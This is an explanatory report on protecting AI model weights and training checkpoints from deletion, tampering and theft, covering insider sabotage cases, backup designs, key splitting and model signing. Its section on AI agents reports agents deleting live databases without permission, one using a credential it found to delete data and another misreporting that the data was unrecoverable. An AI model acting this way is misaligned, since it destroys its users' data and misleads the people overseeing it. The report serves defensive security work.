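Kandula Nagaraju worked at NCS, a Singapore IT company, on a 20-person team that ran a system for testing new software. NCS dismissed him for poor performance in October 2022, and he left in mid-November. He used his administrator login to get back into the system several times between January 6 and 17, 2023, according to The Tatva's *Indian techie jailed in Singapore for hacking ex-employer’s servers*. The Indian newspaper Udayavani reports that he tested deletion scripts during these logins, returned 13 times in March and ran the final script on March 18 and 19. It deleted about 180 virtual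 servers, one at a time.

His former colleagues found the system unreachable the next day and could not repair it. The servers held no sensitive information, but NCS put its loss at S$918,000, or about US$678,000. A court sentenced Nagaraju to two years and eight months in jail, according to Information Age's *Fired IT worker jailed for deleting servers*.

### The Akhter brothers at Opexus

Investigators reconstructed the fourth case almost minute by minute. The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a Washington company whose software helps more than 45 federal agencies manage records such as audits and freedom of information requests. Both had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015 and gone to prison. Opexus hired them in 2023 and 2024. It told CyberScoop that it had run seven-year background checks on them, which is probably why it missed the convictions.

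The company learned of their records after a banking regulator vetted Sohaib for work on its data, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). It fired both men in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **4:50 p.m.** The company disables Sohaib's account and remote connection. Muneeb's stay active.
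- **4:55 p.m.** Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access.
- **4:56 p.m.** Muneeb blocks other users from a government database, then deletes it.
- **4:59 p.m.** He asks an AI tool how to clear the database servers' logs.
- **5:52 p.m.** He has deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds.

That evening he also copied 1,805 files to a USB drive. Three days later a co-conspirator erased both brothers' work laptops by reinstalling the operating systems. Mandiant, which investigated the breach, counted 34 deleted databases, but prosecutors still used the figure of 96 after the trial, so 96 is probably closer to the true number.

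Opexus had backups, but the newest one for the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, was four days old. The agency permanently lost everything entered since then, along with its audit logs, according to a letter from the National Archives (2025). For the developer of the example training run, repeating four days of computing would cost about $26 million.

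Both brothers signed plea agreements on April 15, 2026. Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib changed his mind partway through the hearing and chose to represent himself. The judge ruled that prosecutors could still show the jury the statement of facts he had signed (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026).

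On May 7 the jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. He faces up to 21 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, but not which brother it is for.

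### What the cases have in common

| Employer | Time from departure to deletion | Access used | What the insider deleted | Reported cost | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Five months | AWS key that still worked | 456 virtual machines | Over $2.4 million | 24 months |
| First Republic | Hours | Work laptop he had kept | Code repositories and logs | At least $220,621 | 24 months |
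| NCS | Four months | Administrator login | About 180 test servers | S$918,000 | 32 months |
| Opexus | Six minutes | Account still active | About 96 databases | Not published | Hearing listed for December 2026 |

All four men still had working access after their jobs ended, and none demanded money. Two acted within hours and two waited for months, so a company that watches its systems closely for only a week after someone leaves would miss half of these attacks.

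The costs are much lower than those of a lost training run, mainly because virtual machines and test servers are fairly cheap to rebuild. A script that deletes 456 machines could delete 456 checkpoints just as easily. The sample also overrepresents insiders who left traces. Brody and Muneeb Akhter both tried to destroy the logs, and someone who succeeded might never be charged, because the employer could mistake the deletion for an accident.

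A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 acts of computer sabotage by insiders between 1996 and 2002 and found the same weakness. Former employees and contractors made up 59% of the attackers. Employers had given 90% of the attackers administrator or similar privileges when hiring them, but only 43% had authorised access at the time of the attack. The others used colleagues' accounts, shared accounts, hidden accounts they had created earlier, or similar routes. Withdrawing official access was therefore not enough in more than half of the cases. The study covers only attacks that happened, so it can't show how often companies leave access open after a dismissal and no harm follows.

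### The ByteDance intern

The closest known case at an AI developer involved disruption of training, not deletion. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with colleagues' model training. The company said the intern was unhappy with how the team divided its resources, and had repeatedly denied involvement and blamed other interns.

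Anonymous accounts circulating in China described code that changed random seeds and optimizer settings and stopped training jobs at unpredictable moments. They also alleged that the intern had hidden commands in checkpoint files. In some file formats, such commands run automatically when a program loads the file. Such damage can take longer to discover than a deletion, because an engineer whose run keeps failing will first suspect an ordinary bug.

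Rumours put the loss at tens of millions of dollars and the number of affected GPUs at more than 8,000. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had affected a research project, not its commercial models. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case in November 2024.

At the $2.74 per GPU-hour used earlier, 8,000 GPUs cost about $526,000 a day. A loss of $10 million would mean the whole cluster's time was wasted for 19 days, while the damages ByteDance sought would cover about two days. ByteDance had a reason to play down the harm, but as a plaintiff it also had a reason to claim everything it could prove, so the rumoured losses were probably too high.

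### AI agents with permission to delete

AI agents have also deleted live data, with no aggrieved employee involved, because they had more access than the task needed. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. Its messages then wrongly indicated that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's ordinary rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the service would automatically separate development and live databases.

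A case from April 2026 looks more like Ramesh's. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that a coding agent hit a login problem while working on a test system, searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent used it to delete the live database in about nine seconds, and the hosting company's system erased the attached backups at the same time. The hosting company later recovered the data.

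Companies don't always accept that the agent was at fault. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system the previous December, which interrupted a cost-reporting service in China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said any tool could have caused the same outage. That explanation supports treating the problem as one of access, but broad permissions are more dangerous when given to an agent than to a careful engineer, because an agent can also search for credentials and act faster than a person could intervene.

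### Closing off access

The Opexus case is close to a controlled test of cutting access early. The company fired two brothers in the same meeting, and the one whose access it had already cut could not get in. Cutting access a few minutes before the meeting would be safer still, even if the employee notices and guesses why. Disabling an account may not end open sessions, so administrators have to close those separately. They also need to lock the employee's laptop remotely in case the employee keeps it, as Brody did.

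Notice periods make this harder. NCS told Nagaraju about his dismissal weeks before his last day. During the notice period, a company can pay the employee to stay at home or move them to work that needs no administrator rights.

**Forgotten credentials.** A personnel system lists a person's official accounts but may not include an AWS key like Ramesh's. When someone leaves, the company also has to look for keys they created, passwords they shared with colleagues and automated jobs that run under their name. After Sohaib Akhter was fired, he emailed dozens of government employees to say that all Opexus staff used the same username and password to reach the databases. He had a grudge, so the claim may be unreliable. If it was true, disabling his own account would have protected the databases only as long as he couldn't reach the network. Companies have to change every shared password that a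 departing employee knew.

**A second person's approval.** Requiring a colleague to approve large deletions would probably have stopped Ramesh and Nagaraju, who each acted alone through a single login. It would protect less well against Brody, who could open sessions in other people's names, unless each approver had to use a physical security key. It would also fail if the approver was an accomplice. For example, if Opexus had left both brothers' accounts active, one could have approved the other's requests. Training jobs produce too many checkpoints for a person to approve every deletion, so a developer could apply the rule only to bulk deletions and long-term copies. An agent's request should go to a person, because a second agent with the same instructions might make the same mistake.

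Backups should have a separate administrator who has no control over the live data, and nobody who can delete the live data should be able to delete the backups. An angry employee in either job could then destroy only one copy. This is difficult for small teams because the same two or three engineers often run everything, and one may know another's passwords. In that case, cloud storage locks that even administrators can't remove would protect the backups for a fixed period. The separation also has to apply to AI agents. An agent that helps run a training cluster doesn't need credentials for the backup account, and the developer should keep those credentials out of any file the agent can read.

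## Backups that survive an attack without making weights easier to steal

To recover from an attack, a developer needs several copies of its files, in different places and under different people's control, but keeping its weights secret requires few copies and few people who can reach them. RAND warns that a developer can protect its main systems thoroughly and still have its weights stolen from one less secure copy.

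A thief needs to reach only one copy, while a saboteur has to reach them all. Suppose that in any year a thief has a 2% chance of stealing each copy, a saboteur has a 2% chance of destroying each one, and the chances are independent. With n copies,

chance of theft = 1 − 0.98^n

chance of losing every copy = 0.02^n.

| Copies | Chance of theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
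| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

The second copy makes total loss 50 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of theft. A third copy adds about two more percentage points of theft risk and prevents very little, because total loss is already improbable.

In practice, the chances of losing each copy are rarely independent. An intruder could delete all of Code Spaces' copies from one control panel, and NotPetya reached all of Maersk's domain controllers except one that a power cut had disconnected. If one administrator can delete all three copies, the chance of total loss is roughly the chance that an attacker takes over that administrator's account. A developer therefore gains more by putting its second copy under separate control than by adding a third, and it has fewer copies to guard against theft.

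### The 3-2-1 rule

Backup specialists often recommend the 3-2-1 rule, which the photographer Peter Krogh popularised in the 2000s. It calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off site. The third copy helps if one of the backups fails during a restore. Using two kinds of storage protects against a fault that affects every drive of one type, and the off-site copy protects against fire and flood.

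The rule works well against accidents, but an attacker with the right credentials may delete all three copies over the network. Many specialists now add that one copy should be offline or immutable. An immutable copy has the same protection as the strictest cloud locks described earlier. An offline copy, such as a tape on a shelf, can't be attacked over the network, but anyone who gets to the shelf can destroy it.

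A company chooses its backups by deciding how much recent work it is willing to lose (its recovery point) and how long a restore may take (its recovery time). On the example cluster, a lost day of training and an idle day each cost about $6.6 million in computing. With a weekly offline copy that takes two days to restore, the developer could lose up to nine days of computing, worth $59 million. A daily copy with a 12-hour restore would reduce the maximum loss to about $10 million.

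A full training state includes the weights, so every backup of a training run is also a complete copy of the model. Under the 3-2-1 rule, which was not designed for model weights, a developer would keep three copies of the example model's training state, 72 TB in total, in at least two places. A thief would need to steal only one copy to get the model.

### RAND's limits on copies

RAND's limits on copies get stricter with each security level. The backup tools in its SL1 benchmark are meant to help staff remove compromised devices and accounts quickly, not to restore weights.

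At SL2, a developer stores weights only on servers, encrypts them with 256-bit keys, and keeps all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Researchers may copy weights to another server if it has the same protections, and the developer either blocks other copies or regularly searches the network for them. A backup server with these protections fits the rules.

SL3 is harder to combine with backups. Weights must stay in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and at most 20 people can be able to copy them. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new copy of the full weights. The machines that store weights can't also serve other organisations, and no outside service may have access to the weights. A backup with another cloud provider would probably break these rules, because ordinary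 cloud storage runs on shared machines. A developer could argue that encrypting the weights before uploading them denies the provider access, but RAND's wording doesn't make clear whether that is enough.

Approvers also couldn't review every checkpoint from a training run. The example run saves one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. RAND lets approvers authorise a fixed number of copies in advance, so they could approve a rolling set, such as the latest ten checkpoints and one a day for the past month. They should also approve restores in advance, because a restore creates another full copy. Otherwise the cluster could sit idle while the company looks for an executive whose account the attacker hasn't taken over.

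SL4 requires the developer to keep weights only in protected sites that are physically separate from everything else. A site can be a single device or a whole data centre, and several sites may each hold a copy. Hardware such as deliberately slow cables limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests limiting the total data leaving over all continuous connections to about 5% of the weights' size a year, but says the right figure needs more research. Changes to the software that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours for review. If a restore depended on such a change, the wait alone would cost the example cluster $6.6 million in idle hardware.

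At SL5, the developer can store weights either in special hardware or on a completely isolated network, from which at most 50 GB of data may leave each month by any route. It keeps no spare way to recover encryption keys, so if a key is lost, the data is, in RAND's words, "lost forever". This stops a thief from exploiting a recovery system, but an attacker can then destroy the model by erasing only the key. Staff must follow the security rules even while systems are down, so they couldn't connect an unapproved drive to speed up a repair.

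The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about several of these limits. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Some considered output caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable. They hardly matter for backups, because copying the weights over the network would take two years even under a cap ten times looser than RAND's 5%.

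### Copying the example model under the caps

The SL4 cap would let 5% of 4 TB, or 200 GB, leave the site each year. One copy of the example model's weights would take

4,000 GB ÷ 200 GB per year = 20 years.

Under the SL5 limit, it would take

4,000 GB ÷ 50 GB per month = 80 months.

| | Weights (4 TB) | Full training state (24 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 cap, 200 GB a year | 20 years | 120 years |
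| SL5 limit, 50 GB a month | 6 years 8 months | 40 years |

SL5 includes every SL4 measure, so the 5% cap would still apply to network connections. SL5 adds a 50 GB limit that also covers discs, drives and paper. That limit comes to 600 GB a year, or 15% of the example model's weights. Because it is a fixed amount, it would be stricter than the 5% cap only for weights larger than 12 TB.

RAND's advice for SL3 implies an even tighter cap. A thief who copied just 4 bits of each weight could still get a model that works fairly well, and even part of the weights might be useful. RAND therefore advises developers to set output limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. Applying this to SL4 would let only 20 GB a year leave the site, so a full copy would take 200 years.

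The caps on outgoing data would block a backup as well as a thief, because both would send the same data out of the site. A backup therefore has to leave another way. RAND's SL4 cap covers continuous connections, and the SL3 procedure for approved copying still applies. Staff could probably load the weights onto an approved drive inside one protected site and carry it to another. RAND allows several sites to hold copies, which suggests that it permits some way of moving them.

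RAND's rules for removable devices are stricter at SL5. Each device may hold at most 1% of the weights, or 40 GB for the example model, and everything on it counts towards the monthly limit. There is an exception for secure hardware.

### Secure hardware as a backup

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores secret keys and uses them without releasing them. RAND proposes a similar device that would hold a whole model. It would answer prompts and perhaps fine-tune the model, but it could not output the weights. Staff would load the weights onto the device inside the isolated network and could then take it out with the weights sealed inside. RAND exempts the device from the 50 GB limit because a thief who took it still couldn't read the weights.

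If an attacker wiped the developer's main systems, such a device in another building would still hold a working model that the developer could sell. But the developer couldn't get the weights out either, and without them or the optimizer's values, it couldn't resume the original training run. RAND left open whether the devices should be able to pass weights to one another. If they can't, the developer can replace the copy on a broken device only from the original weights.

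RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call it a secure weight module in *AI Security Priorities* and say a production-ready version is probably several years away. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among measures to improve AI security. One project the paper proposes is a chip that would only run the model, with weights written once into its memory, so the developer couldn't fine-tune the copy.

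Gekker and colleagues also want these devices to erase their secrets when they detect tampering. That would stop a thief, but a saboteur who reached the device could trigger the erasure. A developer should therefore not rely on such devices for its only spare copy.

Confidential computing, a related technique that is available now, protects data while a processor is using it by keeping it in an area of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read. Gekker and colleagues report that most current work applies it to running finished models and that training needs similar protection, including for checkpoints that represent months of computing.

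### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force brings together security specialists, engineers and executives from AI developers, data-centre operators, chip companies and government. According to its publication *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it wants American AI developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published its first draft standard in March 2026.

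The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Isolated areas inside it, called weight enclaves, contain the systems that work directly with the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit in one building. A developer may have several enclaves but can't link them directly by network, and any transfer above an enclave's bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft doesn't set the limit.

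This is more favourable to backups than RAND's version of SL5, which would count an encrypted drive towards the monthly limit. Under the draft, staff could carry a full training state from one enclave to another every day. The largest hard drives now hold more than 30 TB, so the example model's 24 TB would fit on one. Splitting it across eight drives would be faster, taking about 3.3 hours to copy at 250 MB per second per drive.

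The draft lists availability as an objective but has no family of controls for backup, so a developer can follow it without keeping a second enclave or testing a restore. It adapts a catalogue of 20 control families from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but leaves out ten, including contingency planning, which covers backups, alternative storage sites and recovery.

The complete standard will probably include backup requirements, because it is to build on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 rules for cloud systems. Those rules incorporate FedRAMP High, the strictest requirements for civilian agencies' cloud services, which include contingency planning.

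The choice of a backup site arguably belongs in the first draft, because that draft is meant for measures with long lead times. If only an enclave may hold a readable copy of the weights, a developer that wants to restore a model elsewhere needs a second enclave. This is another guarded, shielded building, which takes as long to construct as the first.

Some of the draft's rules would slow a restore. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature may run in an enclave, and interactive coding there is forbidden, so an engineer with a damaged checkpoint couldn't write a repair script on the spot. At least two people, one of them with the highest internal clearance, must approve the most sensitive operations on weights. A developer could avoid much of the delay by testing and signing its recovery tools in advance and keeping them inside the enclave.

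A future AI treaty could add another reason to limit copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, because inspectors would have to monitor everywhere the model runs. An offline backup doesn't run anything, but inspectors would still want to know where it was and whether anyone had loaded it.

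### What developers have promised

Developers' public security commitments are mostly about theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to secure their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public commitment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which a developer promises measures based on RAND's study once its models show dangerous capabilities. The measures are meant to make theft extremely difficult for criminals and eventually for states, and to limit access to training systems, code and weights. The quoted passage contains no commitment on backups.

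Gekker and colleagues summarise the largest developers' positions on confidential computing. OpenAI has called for extending it to AI chips, and Anthropic has co-written a paper on running models confidentially. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes confidential computing for its highest-risk models, but none of these measures would restore a deleted checkpoint.

Researchers have a similar blind spot. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that governments and companies pay too little attention to whether models have been secretly altered. Its example of a threat to availability is flooding a data centre with traffic, which would interrupt a service but leave the model intact.

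A developer may keep excellent backups without mentioning them in its safety policy, since these policies address risks to the public and publishing backup details would help attackers. The policies are weak evidence about developers' backups. But a company that publicly commits to keeping fewer copies, without a matching commitment on recovery, gives its security team a reason to delete spare copies but none to replace them.

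### Splitting a key among several people

Encryption eases the conflict between secrecy and recovery. An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without its key, so a developer can store encrypted copies in several places and concentrate on guarding a 32-byte key instead of a 4 TB file. But the key must also be kept both secret and recoverable. A single holder could lose or misuse it, while giving copies to five people gives a thief five people to target.

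In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key into shares. A company can make five shares so that any three recover the key and any two reveal nothing about it. This works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points.

To see how it works, suppose the key is the number 42. The company picks two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and forms the curve

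f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x².

It calculates the curve at x = 1 to 5, divides each result by 97 and keeps the remainder. Using remainders from division by a prime number removes clues that the size of a share would otherwise give.

| Custodian | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 15 + 8 = 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 42 + 30 + 32 = 104 | 7 |
| 3 | 42 + 45 + 72 = 159 | 62 |
| 4 | 42 + 60 + 128 = 230 | 36 |
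| 5 | 42 + 75 + 200 = 317 | 26 |

The company then erases the key and the two random numbers. When custodians 1, 2 and 3 meet, they combine their shares with fixed multipliers that depend only on which custodians are present:

3 × 65 − 3 × 7 + 62 = 236, which leaves 42 after division by 97.

Custodians 3, 4 and 5 use different multipliers and get the same key:

10 × 62 − 15 × 36 + 6 × 26 = 236, which again leaves 42.

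Custodians 1 and 2 alone can't narrow down the key, because each of the 97 possible keys matches exactly one curve through their two points. A real system works the same way with a 256-bit key and a much larger prime, and each share is about as long as the key.

The next table shows why a company might choose three of five. It assumes that each year, each custodian has a 5% chance of giving up a share to a thief and a 5% chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent.

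| Arrangement | Thief gets the key | Company loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 5% | 5% |
| Five people each hold the whole key | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Five shares, all needed | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, makes both loss and theft of the key about 40 times less likely than with a single holder, and a thief would also need the encrypted copy. This estimate holds only if the custodians are independent, so they should not work in the same office or keep their shares in the same password manager. If all five shares sat behind the company's single sign-on, one stolen administrator account could expose them all.

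When a custodian leaves, the company should issue new shares and have the remaining custodians destroy their old ones. Otherwise three former custodians could still rebuild the key. If the company suspects that anyone kept an old share, it should encrypt the backup again with a new key and destroy the old version. The custodians should combine their shares inside a hardware security module, so that none of them sees the whole key.

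ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, uses a similar arrangement to protect the backup of its most important signing key. Seven people in different countries hold shares, and any five can restore it.

This method seems compatible with RAND's SL5 rule against spare ways to recover a key, provided that the key exists only as shares, because combining them is then the normal way to obtain the key. Keeping a spare copy of the whole key in a safe would break the rule. Thiergart and colleagues suggest dividing secret knowledge between people as one way to enforce joint approval, but they do not apply the idea to backups.

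A developer can also let its training cluster make backups that the cluster can't read. The backup program uses hybrid encryption, as ransomware does, but with the company's own public key. The custodians hold shares of the private key. An intruder in the cluster could still steal the model in training but couldn't decrypt older backups.

### Four designs compared

**A locked copy in another cloud account.** This option is fast because the example model's full training state would take about five hours to download at 10 gigabits per second. The developer can add and lock new checkpoints several times a day. If the developer encrypts the files before uploading them, an intruder in the backup account can't read them. The decryption key must stay outside both cloud accounts, because locking the files doesn't protect the key. This design is hard to reconcile with SL3 and probably impossible at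 SL4, because RAND doubts that standard cloud services could meet SL4.

A developer can keep an encrypted copy of its weights on offline drives and split the key among several custodians, so that a thief would have to steal the drives and win over three custodians. Gathering the custodians is likely to take longer than reading the drives, so a restore might take a day or two. Someone who gets into the storage room could destroy the drives without any key shares, which is a reason to keep a second encrypted set elsewhere. Restoring from this backup also loses any training done since staff last updated it, which is up to a week's work if they update it weekly.

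A developer can keep its backups in **a second enclave of equal security**. If the second site has enough spare chips, it can take over within hours. If it has only storage, someone must carry the files back. This design is the most expensive to build, and it roughly doubles the number of places where a thief could find readable weights. The two sites will probably run the same software, so one flaw could open both. Malware could also travel on the drives that carry the backups, as Stuxnet is widely believed to have done to reach the isolated network at Natanz. An insider with clearance for both buildings could attack each in turn.

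**Retraining from protected data and code.** This design creates no extra copy of the weights. For the example run, the delay estimated earlier was 37 days and the total cost was $539 million, and the new model would not match the old one exactly. The developer still has to back up its data and code, which are valuable secrets too. But retraining may be a reasonable plan for a fine-tuned model that costs $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild.

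| Design | Added risk of weight theft | Time to recover the full training state | Who can steal the weights from it | Who can destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked copy in another cloud account | Low if encrypted before upload, otherwise high | About 5 hours, plus time to regain access | Anyone with both the account and the key | Anyone who can erase the key, or the cloud provider |
| Offline copy, split key | Very low | 1 to 2 days | Three custodians with access to the drives | Anyone who reaches the drives, or the loss of three shares |
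| Second enclave | About the same again as the first | Hours with spare chips, about a day without | An insider at that site, or a state that finds a flaw | An insider at that site, or malware carried in on a drive |
| Retraining | None | About 37 days, with different weights | Nobody, though data and code are exposed | Anyone who can delete the data or code |

A developer can use different backup designs for different assets. For finished weights, an offline copy made on release day is enough, with a second set of drives in another city. Datasets, code and logs could go to a locked account with another provider, encrypted before upload, because RAND's limits on copying apply to weights.

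A training run changes too fast to rely on offline copies alone. The developer could also keep recent checkpoints in a locked store inside the same protected site, run by an administrator with no control over the training cluster. These copies would never leave the site, so they wouldn't count towards an output cap, and the same defences would protect them as protect the live weights. The store would not survive a fire or a missile strike, but most of the attacks described so far used valid credentials and ordinary commands, and a store that rejected those commands would have stopped the deletions. Carrying a copy to a second site each day would protect against the loss of the building, though up to one day's training could still be lost.

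The developer also has to test its backups. GitLab didn't discover that its regular backups had failed until it needed them. A full test creates another complete copy of the weights, so at SL3 it needs the same approvals as any other copy. Running the test inside the protected site and erasing the restored copy afterwards would keep the extra exposure short. Between full tests, staff could restore a few randomly chosen parts of a checkpoint and compare their hashes with those recorded when the checkpoint was saved. After a real attack, they would also need to check that nobody had altered the checkpoint before it was backed up.

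## Checking that restored models and code have not been altered

An intruder who could delete a developer's checkpoints could probably have changed them too. Locking checkpoints against changes doesn't prevent this, because the lock also preserves anything the intruder wrote before it took effect. The newest backup, which the developer most wants to restore, is also the most likely to date from the intrusion.

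A criminal who wants a ransom gains little from secretly altering models or code. A government trying to hold back a rival might gain more from altering them than from deleting them, because the rival would keep paying to train a damaged model. An intruder could also plant hidden behaviour in a model, or hide commands in a checkpoint file that run when someone loads it, as the anonymous accounts of the ByteDance case alleged.

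### Hashing a checkpoint in pieces

The usual way to detect a change is to record a file's hash when saving it, then compute the hash again after a restore and compare the two. The standard function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

SHA-256 works through a file in order, so one processor core can't share the work with others. At 2 GB per second, a core would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to hash the example model's 24 TB of full training state. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, recommends hashing each file of a large model separately, and hashing portions of files for the largest models. For the example model, the steps would be:

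1. Divide the 24 TB into 24,000 pieces of 1 GB.
2. Hash each piece, which takes half a second.
3. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which halves their number.
4. Repeat until one hash is left, called the root. This takes 15 rounds.

The result is a hash tree. The guide describes a simpler version, a list of all the hashes plus one root hash computed from the list. The list for the example model would take up 768 KB.

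A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each machine, would have about 12,500 machines, each holding about two pieces of the training state. Each machine could hash its pieces in memory in about a second before sending them to storage. If the pieces were later changed in storage, they would no longer match their hashes.

A toy version shows how a tree locates a change. Suppose a file has eight pieces with the hashes 12, 85, 40, 33, 71, 6, 58 and 24, and the rule for combining two hashes is

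combined hash = last two digits of (3 × left + 7 × right).

Pieces 5 and 6 give 3 × 71 + 7 × 6 = 255, so their combined hash is 55. Now suppose an intruder alters piece 6 and its hash becomes 90. The engineer starts at the root and follows the mismatches down:

| Part of the file | Recorded hash | Hash after restore | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pieces (the root) | 63 | 11 | No |
| Pieces 1 to 4 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
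| Pieces 5 to 8 | 59 | 23 | No |
| Pieces 5 and 6 | 55 | 43 | No |
| Pieces 7 and 8 | 42 | 42 | Yes |
| Piece 5 | 71 | 71 | Yes |
| Piece 6 | 6 | 90 | No |

The developer can then restore piece 6 from another copy of the same checkpoint. An older checkpoint wouldn't work, because training changes the weights at every step.

A list of hashes would find the altered piece just as well, since a computer can compare 24,000 hashes in a moment. Checking the whole file means reading all 24 TB with either method. The tree is more useful for spot checks. To check piece 6 alone, an engineer needs only the root and three other hashes: 71 for piece 5, 42 for pieces 7 and 8, and 50 for pieces 1 to 4. Checking one piece of the example model takes only the root and 15 other hashes.

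### Signatures and public logs

An intruder who can change a checkpoint may also be able to change a list of hashes stored beside it. A digital signature on the list, created with a private key, guards against this. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and an intruder without the private key can't create a valid one for an altered list.

The main free tool for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version in April. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) published the format separately so that others could write compatible tools. An OMS signature is a small file stored beside the model. It lists the name and hash of every file in the model,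 and one signature covers the whole list. To verify a model, the tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

A company can sign with its own long-term key, but a thief who copied that key could sign anything. The OpenSSF project recommends Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-term keys. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new key to that login. The signer then signs the model and throws the key away.

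Sigstore also records each signature in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A verifier can require proof that a signature is in the log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log is meant to stop a rogue insider from releasing models that appear to come from the company. The insider could still sign a model, but the company would see an unexpected entry if somebody was watching the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a program that watches the log and alerts the owners of an identity when someone signs with it.

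Signing has spread mostly among companies that publish models. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's model signing project, said in a July interview, *Signing the Future* (2026), that the model-sharing site Kaggle signs and checks models as users upload them. IBM and Cohere have also adopted the project's signing tool, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). Maruseac expected version 1.2 of the tool soon. Version 2 is to gather other signed statements about a model, such as its test scores, into one file. PyTorch and similar tools don't yet refuse to load a model with a bad signature, though Maruseac hopes they will.

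A developer could use the same tool for its internal checkpoints, because the tool treats a model as a folder of files. Each entry in the public log would show who signed and when, so a company that signed a checkpoint every 18 minutes would reveal the schedule of its training run. The 1.1 releases in late 2025 added support for private Sigstore servers, which avoid this problem. The company's private log would have to be run by an administrator with no control over the training cluster.

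### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a file is identical to the one signed with that key or login, but not that the file was clean when it was signed. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes the same point about plain hashes, which can show that the bytes haven't changed but not "whether they were ever the right bytes". A signature adds evidence of who vouched for the file. If an intruder controls the machine that trains the model, that machine can save an altered checkpoint, hash it correctly and sign it.

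The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its publication. It also advises checking the signature just before loading the model.

Signing systems can also have flaws. On December 3, 2026, Chainguard disclosed in *No, not RSA-2048* that Sigstore had accepted a defective kind of public key, for which one fixed signature was valid for every possible file. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, a thief with one stolen login token could have kept signing files indefinitely with a certificate meant to last ten minutes. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and the maintainers fixed it that day. The model-signing tool relies on Sigstore's Python library, so developers should update that library before they verify a restored model.

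Two days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on models. They said the American government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Sigstore's community had already proposed a timetable for adopting post-quantum signatures. In the meantime, a developer can reduce its dependence on signatures by keeping the hashes where an intruder can't change them.

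### Where to keep the reference hashes

The store for reference hashes should accept new entries from the training cluster but reject changes and deletions, and its administrator should have no control over the cluster. At 80 checkpoints a day, the root hashes total about 2.5 KB. Staff could send them to another company, or print them every evening and put the page in a safe. The full hash lists can stay with the backups, because anyone with the correct root hash can detect changes to them.

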